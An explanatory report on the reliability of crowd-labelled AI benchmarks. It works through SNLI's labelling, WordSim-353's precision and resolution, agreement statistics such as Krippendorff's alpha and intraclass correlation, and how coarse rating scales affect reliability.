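# Granularity, ambiguity, perspective and bias in crowd-labelled AI benchmarks

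## How do labels from a crowd become a measure of an AI system?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers compare AI systems. In a crowd-labelled benchmark, many raters each judge some of the items, and the researchers combine these judgements into an answer key or a score. The raters are usually non-specialists who earn small sums on an online labour market. The method suits tasks whose answers can't be calculated, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether a comment is toxic or how good a summary is.

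Four things limit what a crowd-labelled benchmark can measure: the coarseness of the rating scale (granularity), questions with more than one defensible answer (ambiguity), the standpoint of the people who answer (perspective) and the errors they share (bias). Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) listed the four together in *Metrology for AI* and knew of no earlier work on how accurate crowd labels are as measuring instruments.

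### From a photo caption to a leaderboard

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), one of the most widely used crowd-labelled benchmarks. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A rater or a system decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true ("entailment"), cannot be true ("contradiction") or could be true or false ("neutral"). One item has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella."

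The premise is a caption from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that an earlier crowd wrote for some 30,000 photographs. Bowman and colleagues used captions because in older collections it was often unclear whether two sentences described the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe the same boat, but is neutral towards it if they may describe different boats. A caption ties both sentences to a single scene, which reduces this doubt without quite removing it.

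A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, wrote the hypothesis. The worker saw the caption but not the photograph, and was asked to write one alternative caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The fairy costume caption was the one that might be true, so the pair's first label was neutral. About 2,500 people wrote hypotheses this way.

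For roughly a tenth of the pairs, including every pair in the development and test sets, four more raters each chose a label. Bowman and colleagues at first admitted anyone with a good enough approval record, but found that some raters in an early batch were guessing at random. They deleted that work and restricted the task to about 30 people they trusted. Most of the votes behind the answer key therefore come from a far smaller group than the 2,500 people who wrote the sentences.

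The four further labels for the umbrella pair were neutral, entailment, contradiction and neutral. The author's own label was also neutral, which gave neutral three of the five votes. Any label with at least three votes became the aggregated label, often called the "gold" label, so the answer key lists the pair as neutral. About 2% of pairs had no such majority, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of their experiments. All five raters agreed on 58.3% of pairs. On 6.8%, the majority chose a different label from the person who wrote the sentence.

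The metric is accuracy, the share of items on which a system's output matches the aggregated label. A system that outputs "entailment" for the umbrella pair scores zero on that item, although one of the five raters gave the same answer. It would also score zero for "entailment" on a pair that all five raters had called a contradiction.

Researchers then rank systems by accuracy. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, listed three neural networks with SNLI test accuracies of 80.6%, 81.5% and 86.7%. The gap between the two weaker networks is just under 90 items out of some 9,800. The best network was already close to the raters, whose individual labels matched the aggregated label 89.0% of the time (a slightly inflated figure, since each rater's own label is one of the five votes). That left little room for fine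 comparisons, so Williams and colleagues built a harder successor, MultiNLI. They followed the same procedure on ten genres of text with 387 raters, about whom they had no demographic information. Individual labels matched the aggregated label about as often as before, at 88.7%, while the best network's accuracy fell to about 72%. The team withheld the test labels and opened permanent competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests.

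Such votes stay in use for years. The umbrella pair is in SNLI's development set, which *Lost in Inference* (2024) used to evaluate large language models, again leaving out the items that lacked a majority.

### Three uses of a crowd

SNLI's raters wrote an answer key. Researchers pay for such a key once and can then score any number of systems at almost no cost, but an error in the key raises or lowers every system's score until somebody corrects it.

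Raters can also score a system's outputs directly, often on a Likert scale, which has a few ordered steps, such as from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "very good". This works for essays, translations and conversations, where thousands of different outputs may be good. However, each new system needs new ratings, and if a stricter group of raters grades it, its score will be lower even if its outputs are no worse.

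The remaining use of labels is to compare two systems' outputs. A rater sees both systems' answers to the same request and picks the better one, and each system's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Raters don't have to agree on what a rating of 4 means, but a system can win most of its comparisons with poor answers if the other system's are worse. Welty and colleagues describe a related method, the A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to two groups of users and compares what the users do, so nobody has to make an explicit judgement.

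Most current benchmarks use answer keys. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer, while 13.0% used human ratings of outputs. Many of the stored answers did not come from crowds, since 43.3% of the benchmarks contained items that their authors had written by hand and 38.2% drew on exams and other existing sources. Only 16.0% used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty to compare results.

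### Reliability and validity

However researchers use a crowd, the reliability of its labels is a separate question from their validity. A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it would give the same result, and valid to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure.

Suppose the designers of a quiz benchmark ask ten raters to name the capital of Australia from memory, and nine write "Sydney". The designers repeat the exercise with ten other people, and again nine write "Sydney". The label is highly reliable but wrong, and a system that correctly answers "Canberra" loses a point. Excellent reliability therefore does not establish good validity, although poor reliability does rule it out, because labels that change at every repetition cannot be tracking anything about the items.

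Instructions can produce the same effect. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) discusses guidelines that required raters to treat geographic relations as static when marking relations between people and places. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital counts as evidence that she is located in the capital. Raters who follow the rule will agree with one another. In Aroyo and Welty's experience, increasingly precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality.

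### Measuring agreement: Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers usually estimate reliability from how alike the raters' labels are. The raw percentage of agreement is a poor guide, because raters who assign labels at random will sometimes agree, and will agree very often if one label is much more common than the rest. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The most general one in wide use is Krippendorff's alpha, which accepts any number of raters, missing labels, and both categories and numerical scales. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

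$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} o_{ck}\,\delta_{ck}^2, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} n_c n_k\,\delta_{ck}^2 .$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Among items with at least two labels, $n$ is the total number of labels and $n_c$ is the number that are label $c$. The term $o_{ck}$ is a weighted count of how often labels $c$ and $k$ occur together on an item. It includes each pair of raters in both orders, and a pair on an item with $m$ labels has weight $1/(m-1)$. The penalty for a mismatch is $\delta_{ck}^2$, which for unordered categories is 0 if the labels are the same and 1 if they differ.

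An invented table of four sentence pairs and three raters shows the calculation.

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| 2 | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| 3 | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| 4 | neutral | neutral | neutral |

Three raters form three pairs of labels on each item, so the four items give twelve pairs. Two of them differ, both on item 2, so $D_o$ = 2/12 = 0.167. To compute $D_e$, we pool all twelve labels, which gives four entailments, five neutrals and three contradictions. These labels form 66 possible pairs, of which 4×5 + 4×3 + 5×3 = 47 are mismatches, so $D_e$ = 47/66 = 0.712. Alpha is 1 − 0.167/0.712, or about 0.77. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

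Now suppose that items 1, 3 and 4 had each received three neutral labels, with item 2 unchanged. The raters still agree on ten pairs out of twelve. The pool now holds eleven neutrals and one entailment, so only 11 of the 66 possible pairs are mismatches and $D_e$ falls to 0.167. Alpha is exactly 0. This is reasonable, because raters who call nearly everything neutral have given no evidence that they can tell the categories apart. *RedactionBench* (2026) uses alpha because the vast majority of the text in its documents needs no redaction, so raters could reach high raw agreement by marking everything as safe.

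With ordered labels, the penalty for a disagreement can grow with the distance between the labels, so that a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. In Krippendorff's worked example, one set of labels from four raters has an alpha of 0.743 when he treats the values as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as points on an evenly spaced scale. Alpha rises because most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values.

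Conventions vary on how high alpha should be. Social scientists often require at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8, whereas Welty and colleagues give 0.6 as the usual threshold for publishable data in linguistics. Meeting any of these thresholds doesn't show that the labels are valid, because the formula doesn't include the correct answers. If all three raters were wrong about item 1, alpha would still be 0.77.

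### One rater or a panel: the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is a common alternative for numerical ratings. Ratings vary partly because the items differ and partly because raters give different numbers to the same item. The intraclass correlation for one rater, ICC(1), is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. If the two sources contribute equally, ICC(1) is 0.5.

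A benchmark rarely uses one rater's number, though. It uses the mean of a panel, and averaging shrinks the part of the variance that comes from raters. With four raters that part falls to a quarter, and the share due to items rises from 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. This second figure is the intraclass correlation for a panel's mean, ICC(k), where k is the number of raters. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula:

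$$ICC(k) = \frac{k \cdot ICC(1)}{1 + (k-1)\cdot ICC(1)} .$$

Averaging ratings can make them much more reliable. For WordSim-353, a benchmark of word similarity in which 13 people rated every pair of words, Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, calculated a reliability of 0.590 for a single rater and 0.950 for the mean of 13. They recommend that researchers report both figures, since the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the data that people use. They also note that no formula corresponding to ICC(k) is known for majority votes over categories. For SNLI, for example, Bowman and colleagues reported a chance-corrected agreement of 0.70 between individual labels (using Fleiss's kappa, a relative of alpha). The majority-vote labels are presumably more reliable, but it is unclear by how much.

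The basic version of ICC(k) also assumes that the raters are interchangeable draws from a larger population. A high value then means that another panel from that population would give similar average ratings. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), a study of news-quality ratings, used experts chosen for their knowledge of the field, and notes that this may limit how far the result generalises. A panel from a different population could be just as reliable but give different averages.

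### From noise to variation

Early work on crowd labelling judged crowds against existing expert labels. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected ten labels per item from Mechanical Turk on five language tasks that experts had already labelled. The 21,690 labels cost less than 26 dollars in total. When raters scored the emotions in news headlines, the average of four non-experts tracked the experts' ratings about as well as one expert did, although for fear even ten were not enough. On sentence pairs resembling SNLI's, the majority vote matched the experts' labels 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with one another 91% of the time on one part of that data and 96% on another. On the meaning of the word "president", the crowd differed from the experts' labels in one of 177 cases. In that case, nine of the ten raters correctly rejected the experts'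 label, which had classified the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

That last case suggests a weakness in the design, since agreement with experts shows quality only as far as the experts are right. In Aroyo and Welty's work on medical texts, experts marked hemophilia as a cause of hemophilic arthropathy because they knew it was one, although the sentence only mentioned a relationship between the two. The crowd read the sentence more literally. Aroyo and Welty rejected the assumption that every item has one correct label, and argued that disagreement carries information. It can indicate an unclear sentence or a poorly defined category as well as a careless rater.

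The term now in use, "human label variation", comes from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). It means the differences that remain when people give their best judgement and more than one label is plausible. Plank separates this variation from error, such as a slip of attention, and observes that research has largely overlooked how to tell the two apart. The older habit of treating disagreement as technical noise persists, and Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) criticise the "ground truth" approach for it in their review of research from 2020 to 2025.

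### The four problems and random rater error

Some of the variation in crowd labels is random error. A rater might mean to click "neutral" but hit "entailment", or give a 3 on Monday to a summary they would have given a 4 on Tuesday. These errors differ from one rating to the next, so they partly cancel in an average. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, the mean of 16 raters' scores has a standard error of a quarter of a point. Problems of granularity, ambiguity, perspective and bias do not cancel in this way.

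Granularity is how finely a scale lets raters distinguish items. Suppose raters judge two summaries, one adequate and one superb, on a form that offers only "acceptable" and "unacceptable". They all mark both summaries acceptable, so the labels don't record the difference that everyone noticed. Adding more raters would produce the same tie.

Ambiguity is a property of the item or the instruction. In "Maria told Joan that she had won the prize", "she" could be either woman, so one careful reader may say Maria won and another may say Joan did. Adding raters gives a more precise estimate of the split, perhaps 60 to 40, but a majority vote then records the more common answer as the only correct one.

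Differences in perspective come from the raters. A devout rater labels a joke about a priest offensive and a secular rater labels it harmless. Both have thought about it, and each would give the same label again next week. The average label from a large panel is stable here too, but its value depends on the proportion of devout raters the researchers recruited.

Bias is a systematic error that pushes labels in one direction. For example, raters asked to pick the more accurate of two answers tend to pick the longer one, even when the shorter one is correct. If this habit adds half a point to every rating of a long answer, the mean rating for long answers will be half a point too high whether there are 16 raters or 16,000. Bias that all raters share can even raise alpha. Ambiguity and perspective usually lower it, as random error does, so a low alpha is a poor guide to what has gone wrong.

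We can't tell from five labels why the raters disagreed about the umbrella pair. The rater who voted for entailment may have taken "costumed" to mean dressed as a fairy, a strained but not absurd reading. The vote for contradiction looks more like a mistake. To find out, somebody would have to ask the same two raters the same question again.

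## How precise is one well-known crowd-labelled benchmark?

WordSim-353 is a list of 353 pairs of English words, each with a human score from 0 to 10 for how similar the two words are. Researchers use it to check whether a system's similarity scores match people's judgements. It had more than 1,500 citations when Welty and colleagues chose it to show what treating a benchmark as a measuring instrument would mean. Its creators published every individual rating, so we can check much of the argument.

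Thirteen people rated 153 of the word pairs and 16 rated the other 200, all with near-native English (Gabrilovich, 2002, *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*). Reichelt (2024) posted a copy of the raters' instructions and ratings in *Restore word pair similarity files*. A 0 meant "totally unrelated" and a 10 meant "VERY closely related". Raters could give fractions and use a dictionary, but could not consult friends, and they had to treat opposites as similar. Each pair's label is its mean rating, which is 0.31 for "professor" and "cucumber", 5.87 for "tiger" and "zoo" and 9.29 for "journey" and "voyage".

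A system also produces a number for every word pair, and researchers compare the two lists with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the pairs from least to most similar, once by the human means and once by the system's numbers. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$, and $n$ is the number of pairs, then (ignoring ties)

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

The score is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. Only the order matters, so a system can use any scale. ACL's *WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection (State of the art)*, a public results page, lists systems by this score.

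Physicists report a measurement together with the limits of the instrument. A metre stick cannot show that one sheet of paper is thicker than another. A cheap micrometer is marked in hundredths of a millimetre but may give a different reading each time it measures the same sheet. Welty and colleagues took four properties of instruments from metrology, the science of measurement, and estimated each for WordSim-353.

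| Property | Meaning | Estimate for WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How close repeated measurements of one thing are to each other | Mean standard deviation of 1.7 points |
| Repeatability | Precision when the conditions stay the same | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 |
| Reproducibility | Precision when the people, time or place change | Correlation of 0.87 between old and new means |
| Resolution | The smallest difference that the instrument can detect | 1.8 points, at 95% agreement |

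They gave no figure for accuracy, the closeness of a measurement to the true value. Nobody knows the true similarity of "tiger" and "zoo". The only pair with a known answer is "tiger" and "tiger", which the creators included as a check. Every rater scored it 10.

### The spread of ratings and the error of their mean

The standard deviation of 1.7 is an average over the word pairs. About two thirds of the pairs have a standard deviation between 1.16 and 2.24. All raters scored the pair "king" and "cabbage" 0 or 1. Scores for "precedent" and "antecedent" ran from 0 to 9.5, with a mean of 6.04 and a standard deviation of 3.01. Welty and colleagues called WordSim-353 a low-precision instrument.

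That is a fair description of a single rating. However, nobody scores systems against a single rating, and the mean of several is much more precise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings and $k$ is the number of raters, the standard error of the mean is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{1.7}{\sqrt{13}} \approx 0.47 .$$

With 1,300 raters, the spread would still be about 1.7, because people would disagree as much as before, but the standard error of the mean would be only 0.05. The standard error describes how far the published score might move if other raters from the same population had taken part.

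Some of the spread in scores has little effect on the ranking. One rater gave "car" and "automobile" only 5, where seven others gave 10, and gave "stock" and "jaguar" 4, where seven others gave 0. Scoring both pairs nearer the middle of the scale adds to the standard deviation of each, but does little to change their order, because the same person rated both.

Welty and colleagues also looked at the ranking directly. They calculated that 95% of word pairs are statistically equivalent to the nearest 10% of their neighbours, and concluded that the ranks are "nearly meaningless" and that any improvement of one system over another is accidental. This does not follow. A tenth of the list is about 35 places. Suppose that every single pair moved by 35 places when new raters took part. The correlation between the old order and the new one would be

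$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 35^2}{353^2 - 1} \approx 0.94 .$$

So we shouldn't believe that the pair in 200th place is really more similar than the pair in 190th, but the order of the list as a whole is quite stable.

### The same words, rated again

Repeatability, in the strict sense, requires the same rater to judge the same item twice within a short time. WordSim-353 allows one such test because "money" and "cash" appear together twice among the 153 pairs. Ten of the 13 raters gave the same score both times, and the mean changed only from 9.15 to 9.08. But the pair is easy to score, and some raters may have remembered their first answer.

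*SuperSim* (2021), a Swedish dataset, provides a larger test. Five raters scored 69 of its word pairs twice on a scale from 0 to 10, and may or may not have noticed the repeats.

When the five raters judged how related the words were, at least four of them changed their score on 12 of the pairs. "Happy" and "angry" was among the hardest pairs. Most inconsistencies were small enough that each rater still counted as self-consistent, as measured by alpha.

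Welty and colleagues measured repeatability with alpha. The value of 0.59 comes from different people who each rated a pair once, so it includes lasting differences between raters as well as slips. It also applies to single ratings, whereas the mean of 13 ratings has a reliability of about 0.95 by the formula for panels. Wong and Paritosh checked that formula against two new collections of ratings for all 353 pairs. They averaged a sample of each pair's ratings from each collection and calculated alpha between the two sets of averages. Alpha was 0.574 with one rating per pair and 0.940 with 13.

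Those new ratings came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, nearly twenty years after the originals. For the first re-collection, Welty and colleagues reused the original guidelines and again gathered 13 ratings per pair, but from 50 raters who each did part of the list. The new means had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the old ones. The spread was larger, with a mean standard deviation of 2.06. (The paper also has a table of much lower figures, labelled as correlations between the datasets. It gives the original a correlation of 0.739 with itself, which would have to be 1. The numbers match the scores of three of the systems discussed below.)

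*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) compared all three collections. The second re-collection had a correlation of 0.84 with the original, but the two re-collections had a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Two panels recruited in the same way at about the same time therefore produce almost the same order, so the limited number of raters explains little of the disagreement with the original. Most of it must come from what changed between the original collection and the re-collections. The single figure of 0.87 could not separate these two effects.

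Some ratings depend partly on when they were collected. The mean for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, the largest change of any pair. The original ratings ranged from 2 to 9.5 and their mean has a standard error of 0.57, so the fall is almost ten times that error. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, had been in the news when the first raters answered and had died long before the later ones answered. For "Maradona" and "football", the standard deviation rose from 1.13 to 3.56, as expected if some of the new raters didn't know of the footballer. Many of the other large changes also involved names. By contrast, the mean for "king" and "cabbage" stayed at 0.23, and the mean for "situation" and "conclusion" went from 4.81 to 4.80.

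The raters' reading of the task may have changed too. The original raters were asked to score "similarity", but on a scale whose ends were defined by how related the words are. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory shows the difference on its page for SimLex-999, a dataset that measures similarity alone. "Clothes" and "closet" score 8.00 in WordSim-353 but 1.96 in SimLex-999, while "coast" and "shore" score about 9 in both. A rater who took "similar" literally would also give "Arafat" and "peace" a low score. Many of the largest changes involve names, which points to the passage of time as the cause, since a literal reading should have lowered the scores of ordinary pairs such as "clothes" and "closet" just as much. But the date, the recruitment and the division of the work all changed at once, and the correlation of 0.87 can't show how much each contributed.

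### The smallest difference between two word pairs

To estimate resolution, Welty and colleagues built another small benchmark from WordSim-353. They chose 200 combinations of two word pairs, spread evenly from nearly equal means to very different ones. For each combination, thirteen raters decided which pair had the more similar words, or whether the two pairs were equally similar.

When raters compared the pair "computer" and "keyboard" with the pair "planet" and "sun", 80% chose "equally similar". The pairs' mean scores in WordSim-353 are 7.62 and 8.02, a difference of 0.40. When raters compared "baseball" and "season" with "media" and "gain", whose means differ by 3.09, 92% chose "baseball" and "season" as the more similar pair.

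The team then compared these direct judgements with the original means. They ignored every combination whose means differed by less than a set threshold, and counted how often the direct judgement matched the order of the means in the remaining combinations. With no threshold, the two methods agreed about 75% of the time. Agreement reached 95% at a threshold of 1.8 points, which they took as the resolution. The first re-collection had nearly the same resolution, 1.85, despite its larger spread.

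Random error in the means explains a good part of this figure. If two means each have a standard error of 0.47 and the errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.67 (0.47 × √2), so the difference must exceed about 1.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. The direct judgements also contain error and came from different people at a different time, so a somewhat larger threshold is unsurprising.

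Of the 61,425 possible differences between word pairs, 33,359 (54%) are above 1.8 points, though Welty and colleagues called this less than half. They inferred that the rank order "can be quite arbitrary". That is right for neighbouring pairs, but in most comparisons the means can separate the two word pairs, and even below the threshold they are often in the right order. The resolution of 1.8 points also applies only to comparisons between two word pairs. Each system's score combines the evidence from all 353 pairs, so we can't use this resolution to decide how large a difference in rank correlation has to be before one system is better than another.

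### Can WordSim-353 separate four systems?

Welty and colleagues examined this question using four systems from *Large-Scale Learning of Word Relatedness with Constraints* (Halawi, Dror and colleagues, 2012). ESA represents words through a large store of human knowledge such as Wikipedia. TSA adds information on how often people used each word over time, for example in a century of New York Times articles. CLEAR learns from which words occur together in sentences and pulls known synonyms closer together. CLEAR+TSA takes a weighted sum of the CLEAR and TSA scores.

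The table gives each system's rank correlation with the mean ratings in all three collections. The last column gives the average of each system's correlations with 13 individual raters from the original collection.

| System | Original means | First re-collection | Second re-collection | Single raters, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.498 |
| TSA | 0.784 | 0.706 | 0.635 | 0.519 |
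| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.715 | 0.642 | 0.544 |
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.748 | 0.670 | 0.562 |

Welty and colleagues measured how well each of the four systems correlated with individual raters. ESA's correlations ranged from 0.263 to 0.632, and the other systems' varied just as widely. The standard deviations were between 0.108 and 0.127, and all four averages lay within one standard deviation of each other. T-tests on the six pairs of systems gave p-values from 0.19 to 0.72. From these results, they concluded that WordSim-353 is not precise enough to measure any difference between the four systems.

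The low values in the last column are not evidence of this, because a single rating contains more random error than a mean of 13, and random error lowers a correlation. In the standard theory, the correlation shrinks in proportion to the square root of the ratings' reliability. Going from the mean (reliability 0.95) to one rater (0.59) should therefore multiply every system's score by √(0.59/0.95), or 0.79. The actual ratio is between 0.66 and 0.67 for all four systems. This is lower than the theory predicts, perhaps because single raters gave the same whole number to many pairs. Using single raters lowered all the scores by almost the same proportion, which narrowed the gaps between them.

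A more serious problem is that the t-test appears to treat the ratings behind each system's results as if they came from separate groups of people, when the same raters judged the words for all four systems. Suppose three raters have correlations of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 with one system, and 0.36, 0.56 and 0.66 with another. An unpaired test would not detect a significant difference, because the two sets of correlations overlap almost completely. A paired test would, because the second system's correlation is 0.06 higher for every rater.

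The published numbers fit the unpaired formula. The averages for ESA and CLEAR+TSA differ by 0.064, with an unpaired standard error of about 0.048, which gives the reported t of 1.34. In a paired test, the standard error is smaller if the raters who agree most with one system also agree most with the other. The difference becomes significant at the 5% level if the correlation between the two sets of results is above roughly 0.63. Welty and colleagues don't report that correlation, but it is probably high, because a careless or unusual rater will agree poorly with any sensible system. However, Gabrilovich warns that rater 5 in one part of WordSim-353 need not be rater 5 in the other, whereas Welty and colleagues describe 13 people who rated all 353 pairs. Some of their 13 raters may therefore combine the scores of two people.

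The re-collections are a more direct test because they replace all the raters. The four systems kept the same order both times. The gap between ESA and CLEAR+TSA hardly changed (0.102, 0.105 and 0.107), but the gap between TSA and CLEAR shrank from 0.026 to 0.009 and then 0.007.

All three collections use the same words, so they can't show whether the order would hold for other words. Halawi and colleagues had addressed this with a test that treats the word pairs as a sample. It converts each correlation $r$ into

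$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE(z) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}} .$$

With 353 pairs, the standard error is 0.055 for each $z$ and 0.078 for the difference between two of them. CLEAR+TSA is therefore about 3.5 standard errors ahead of ESA, while CLEAR is only 0.9 ahead of TSA. This calculation treats the two correlations as independent although both systems are scored on the same word pairs, which usually overstates the standard error of the difference. Halawi and colleagues reported that CLEAR was significantly better than ESA on WordSim-353, but not than TSA.

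They also tested the systems on two other sets of word pairs. The order was the same again, but the gaps were very different. On a set of 771 pairs, CLEAR scored 0.727, far above TSA at 0.606, which was barely ahead of ESA at 0.603. Some of CLEAR's advantage may come from tuning, since the team chose its settings after seeing results on these same datasets.

Welty and colleagues also correlated the differences between word pairs, rather than the ranks, leaving out differences too small for the benchmark to resolve. They expected this to make the systems harder to tell apart, but the gap between CLEAR and ESA grew slightly, from 0.236 with no threshold to 0.263 with a threshold of 1.8 points. CLEAR also moved ahead of CLEAR+TSA, which they took as further evidence that the benchmark can't separate the systems. But changing the metric can change the ranking even when the ratings have no error.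 The reversal does mean that CLEAR+TSA's lead over CLEAR depends on the choice of rank correlation.

WordSim-353 can therefore separate the best of these four systems from the worst, so the conclusion that it cannot separate them is too strong. But a gap of 0.026, like the one between CLEAR and TSA, is too small to trust. The findings about single ratings and neighbouring word pairs still hold, as does a warning about comparing scores across collections. ESA, the weakest system, scored 0.739 on the original ratings, while CLEAR+TSA, the strongest, scored only 0.670 on the second re-collection. Anyone who compared those two published scores without checking which ratings they were based on would rank the systems in the wrong order.

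## How does the coarseness of a rating scale affect reliability?

Most rating forms allow far fewer answers than WordSim-353, which accepted fractions. On a five-point scale, a rater whose opinion of a summary lies between 3 and 4 has to round it, and two summaries that round to the same number are tied. A finer scale needs less rounding, but raters have to work out for themselves what each number means, so two raters with the same opinion of a summary may give it 70 and 85 out of 100.

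### The cost of rounding

Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 1 and has $m$ evenly spaced points. The gap between neighbouring points is $w = 1/(m-1)$. If a rater's exact opinion is equally likely to fall anywhere within a gap, rounding to the nearest point adds an error with variance

$$\frac{w^2}{12} .$$

On a five-point scale, $w$ is 0.25 and the added variance is about 0.005. On an 11-point scale, the added variance is under 0.001. By comparison, the mean standard deviation between raters in WordSim-353 was 1.7 points on a range of ten. This is 0.17 on a range of one, or a variance of 0.029.

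The table shows how rounding affects reliability if raters' opinions vary by that much before they round. It assumes that items differ enough for a single rater to have a reliability of 0.59 without rounding, the figure for WordSim-353.

| Points on the scale | Variance added by rounding | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the mean of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
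| 7 | 0.002 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| No rounding | 0 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The five-point scale raises the error variance by 18%, so researchers would need about 15 raters instead of 13 for the same precision. Using more than seven points adds little further precision.

Random differences between raters also limit the damage, because a coarse scale hides small differences in quality most when raters agree closely. Suppose two summaries deserve 0.50 and 0.55, and raters can answer 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. If the raters' judgments have a standard deviation of 0.03 before rounding, more than 99% of raters choose 0.50 for both summaries, and the averages are 0.500 and 0.502. If the standard deviation is 0.17, more raters round up for the better summary, and the averages of a very large panel are 0.50 and 0.55.

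Averaging produces values that no single rater could choose. The mean of three ratings from 1 to 5 has 13 possible values, as *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025) points out for SummEval, a benchmark of summaries. But a mean of 3 can come from three 3s or from a 1, a 3 and a 5, and outputs with the same mean aren't necessarily equally good. Having few raters and few scale points also makes it hard to measure how much people disagree, a limitation that *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) acknowledges in its own data. For example, three raters on a three-point scale can produce only ten sets of votes.

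### Merging categories raises agreement

Two raters score four summaries from 1 to 6. The researchers then merge scores 1 to 3 into "poor" and scores 4 to 6 into "good".

| Summary | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Both raters after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | poor |
| B | 2 | 3 | poor |
| C | 4 | 5 | good |
| D | 5 | 6 | good |

The merger raises alpha for unordered categories from −0.08 to 1, because the raters never gave the same score before it and always agree after it. However, the merged labels no longer separate A from B or C from D, although both raters had ranked the summaries A, B, C, D. Alpha for evenly spaced points, which penalises near misses only lightly, was already 0.84 before the merger.

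Part of the rise in raw agreement is due to chance. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026), raters scored texts from −2 to 2 for their use of evidence and of intuition. On average, 48.6% of a text's raters chose its most common evidence score, and 51.0% chose its most common intuition score. After the researchers merged the five scores into two categories, both figures rose to about 71.5%. Most texts had five raters. If five people choose at random among five options, the most common answer gets 46% of the votes on average. With two options, it gets 69%, so guessing alone would produce a rise of about the same size.

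Counting near misses as agreement also overstates reliability. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Two raters' scores for similarity of meaning were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time, but alpha was only 0.33. Two people choosing at random would be that close 52% of the time, and more often if both preferred the middle of the scale.

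### The same number means different things to different raters

Fine scales also have problems. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, note that one rater might give the word "good" a 7 while another gives it an 8, that some raters prefer one region of the scale, and that a rater's standards may change over time. When people in their study scored the same term twice on a nine-point scale, they changed their answer 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. They changed their answers more often when more time passed between the two ratings.

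Raters can differ greatly in how they use the same scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, raters' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another 81%. Raters' rankings were closer to the group's consensus when they chose between two items instead of scoring each one.

A rater who is consistently strict or lenient does little harm if every rater scores every item, because the habit shifts all the items' scores equally. But crowd projects usually give each person only a few items, so an item's mean score depends partly on who happened to rate it. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found a single-rater reliability of zero for most of the qualities that crowd workers scored. Consistent differences between the conversations appeared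 once a statistical model separated out each rater's general leniency. The raters had broadly agreed on which conversations were better, even though they gave them different scores.

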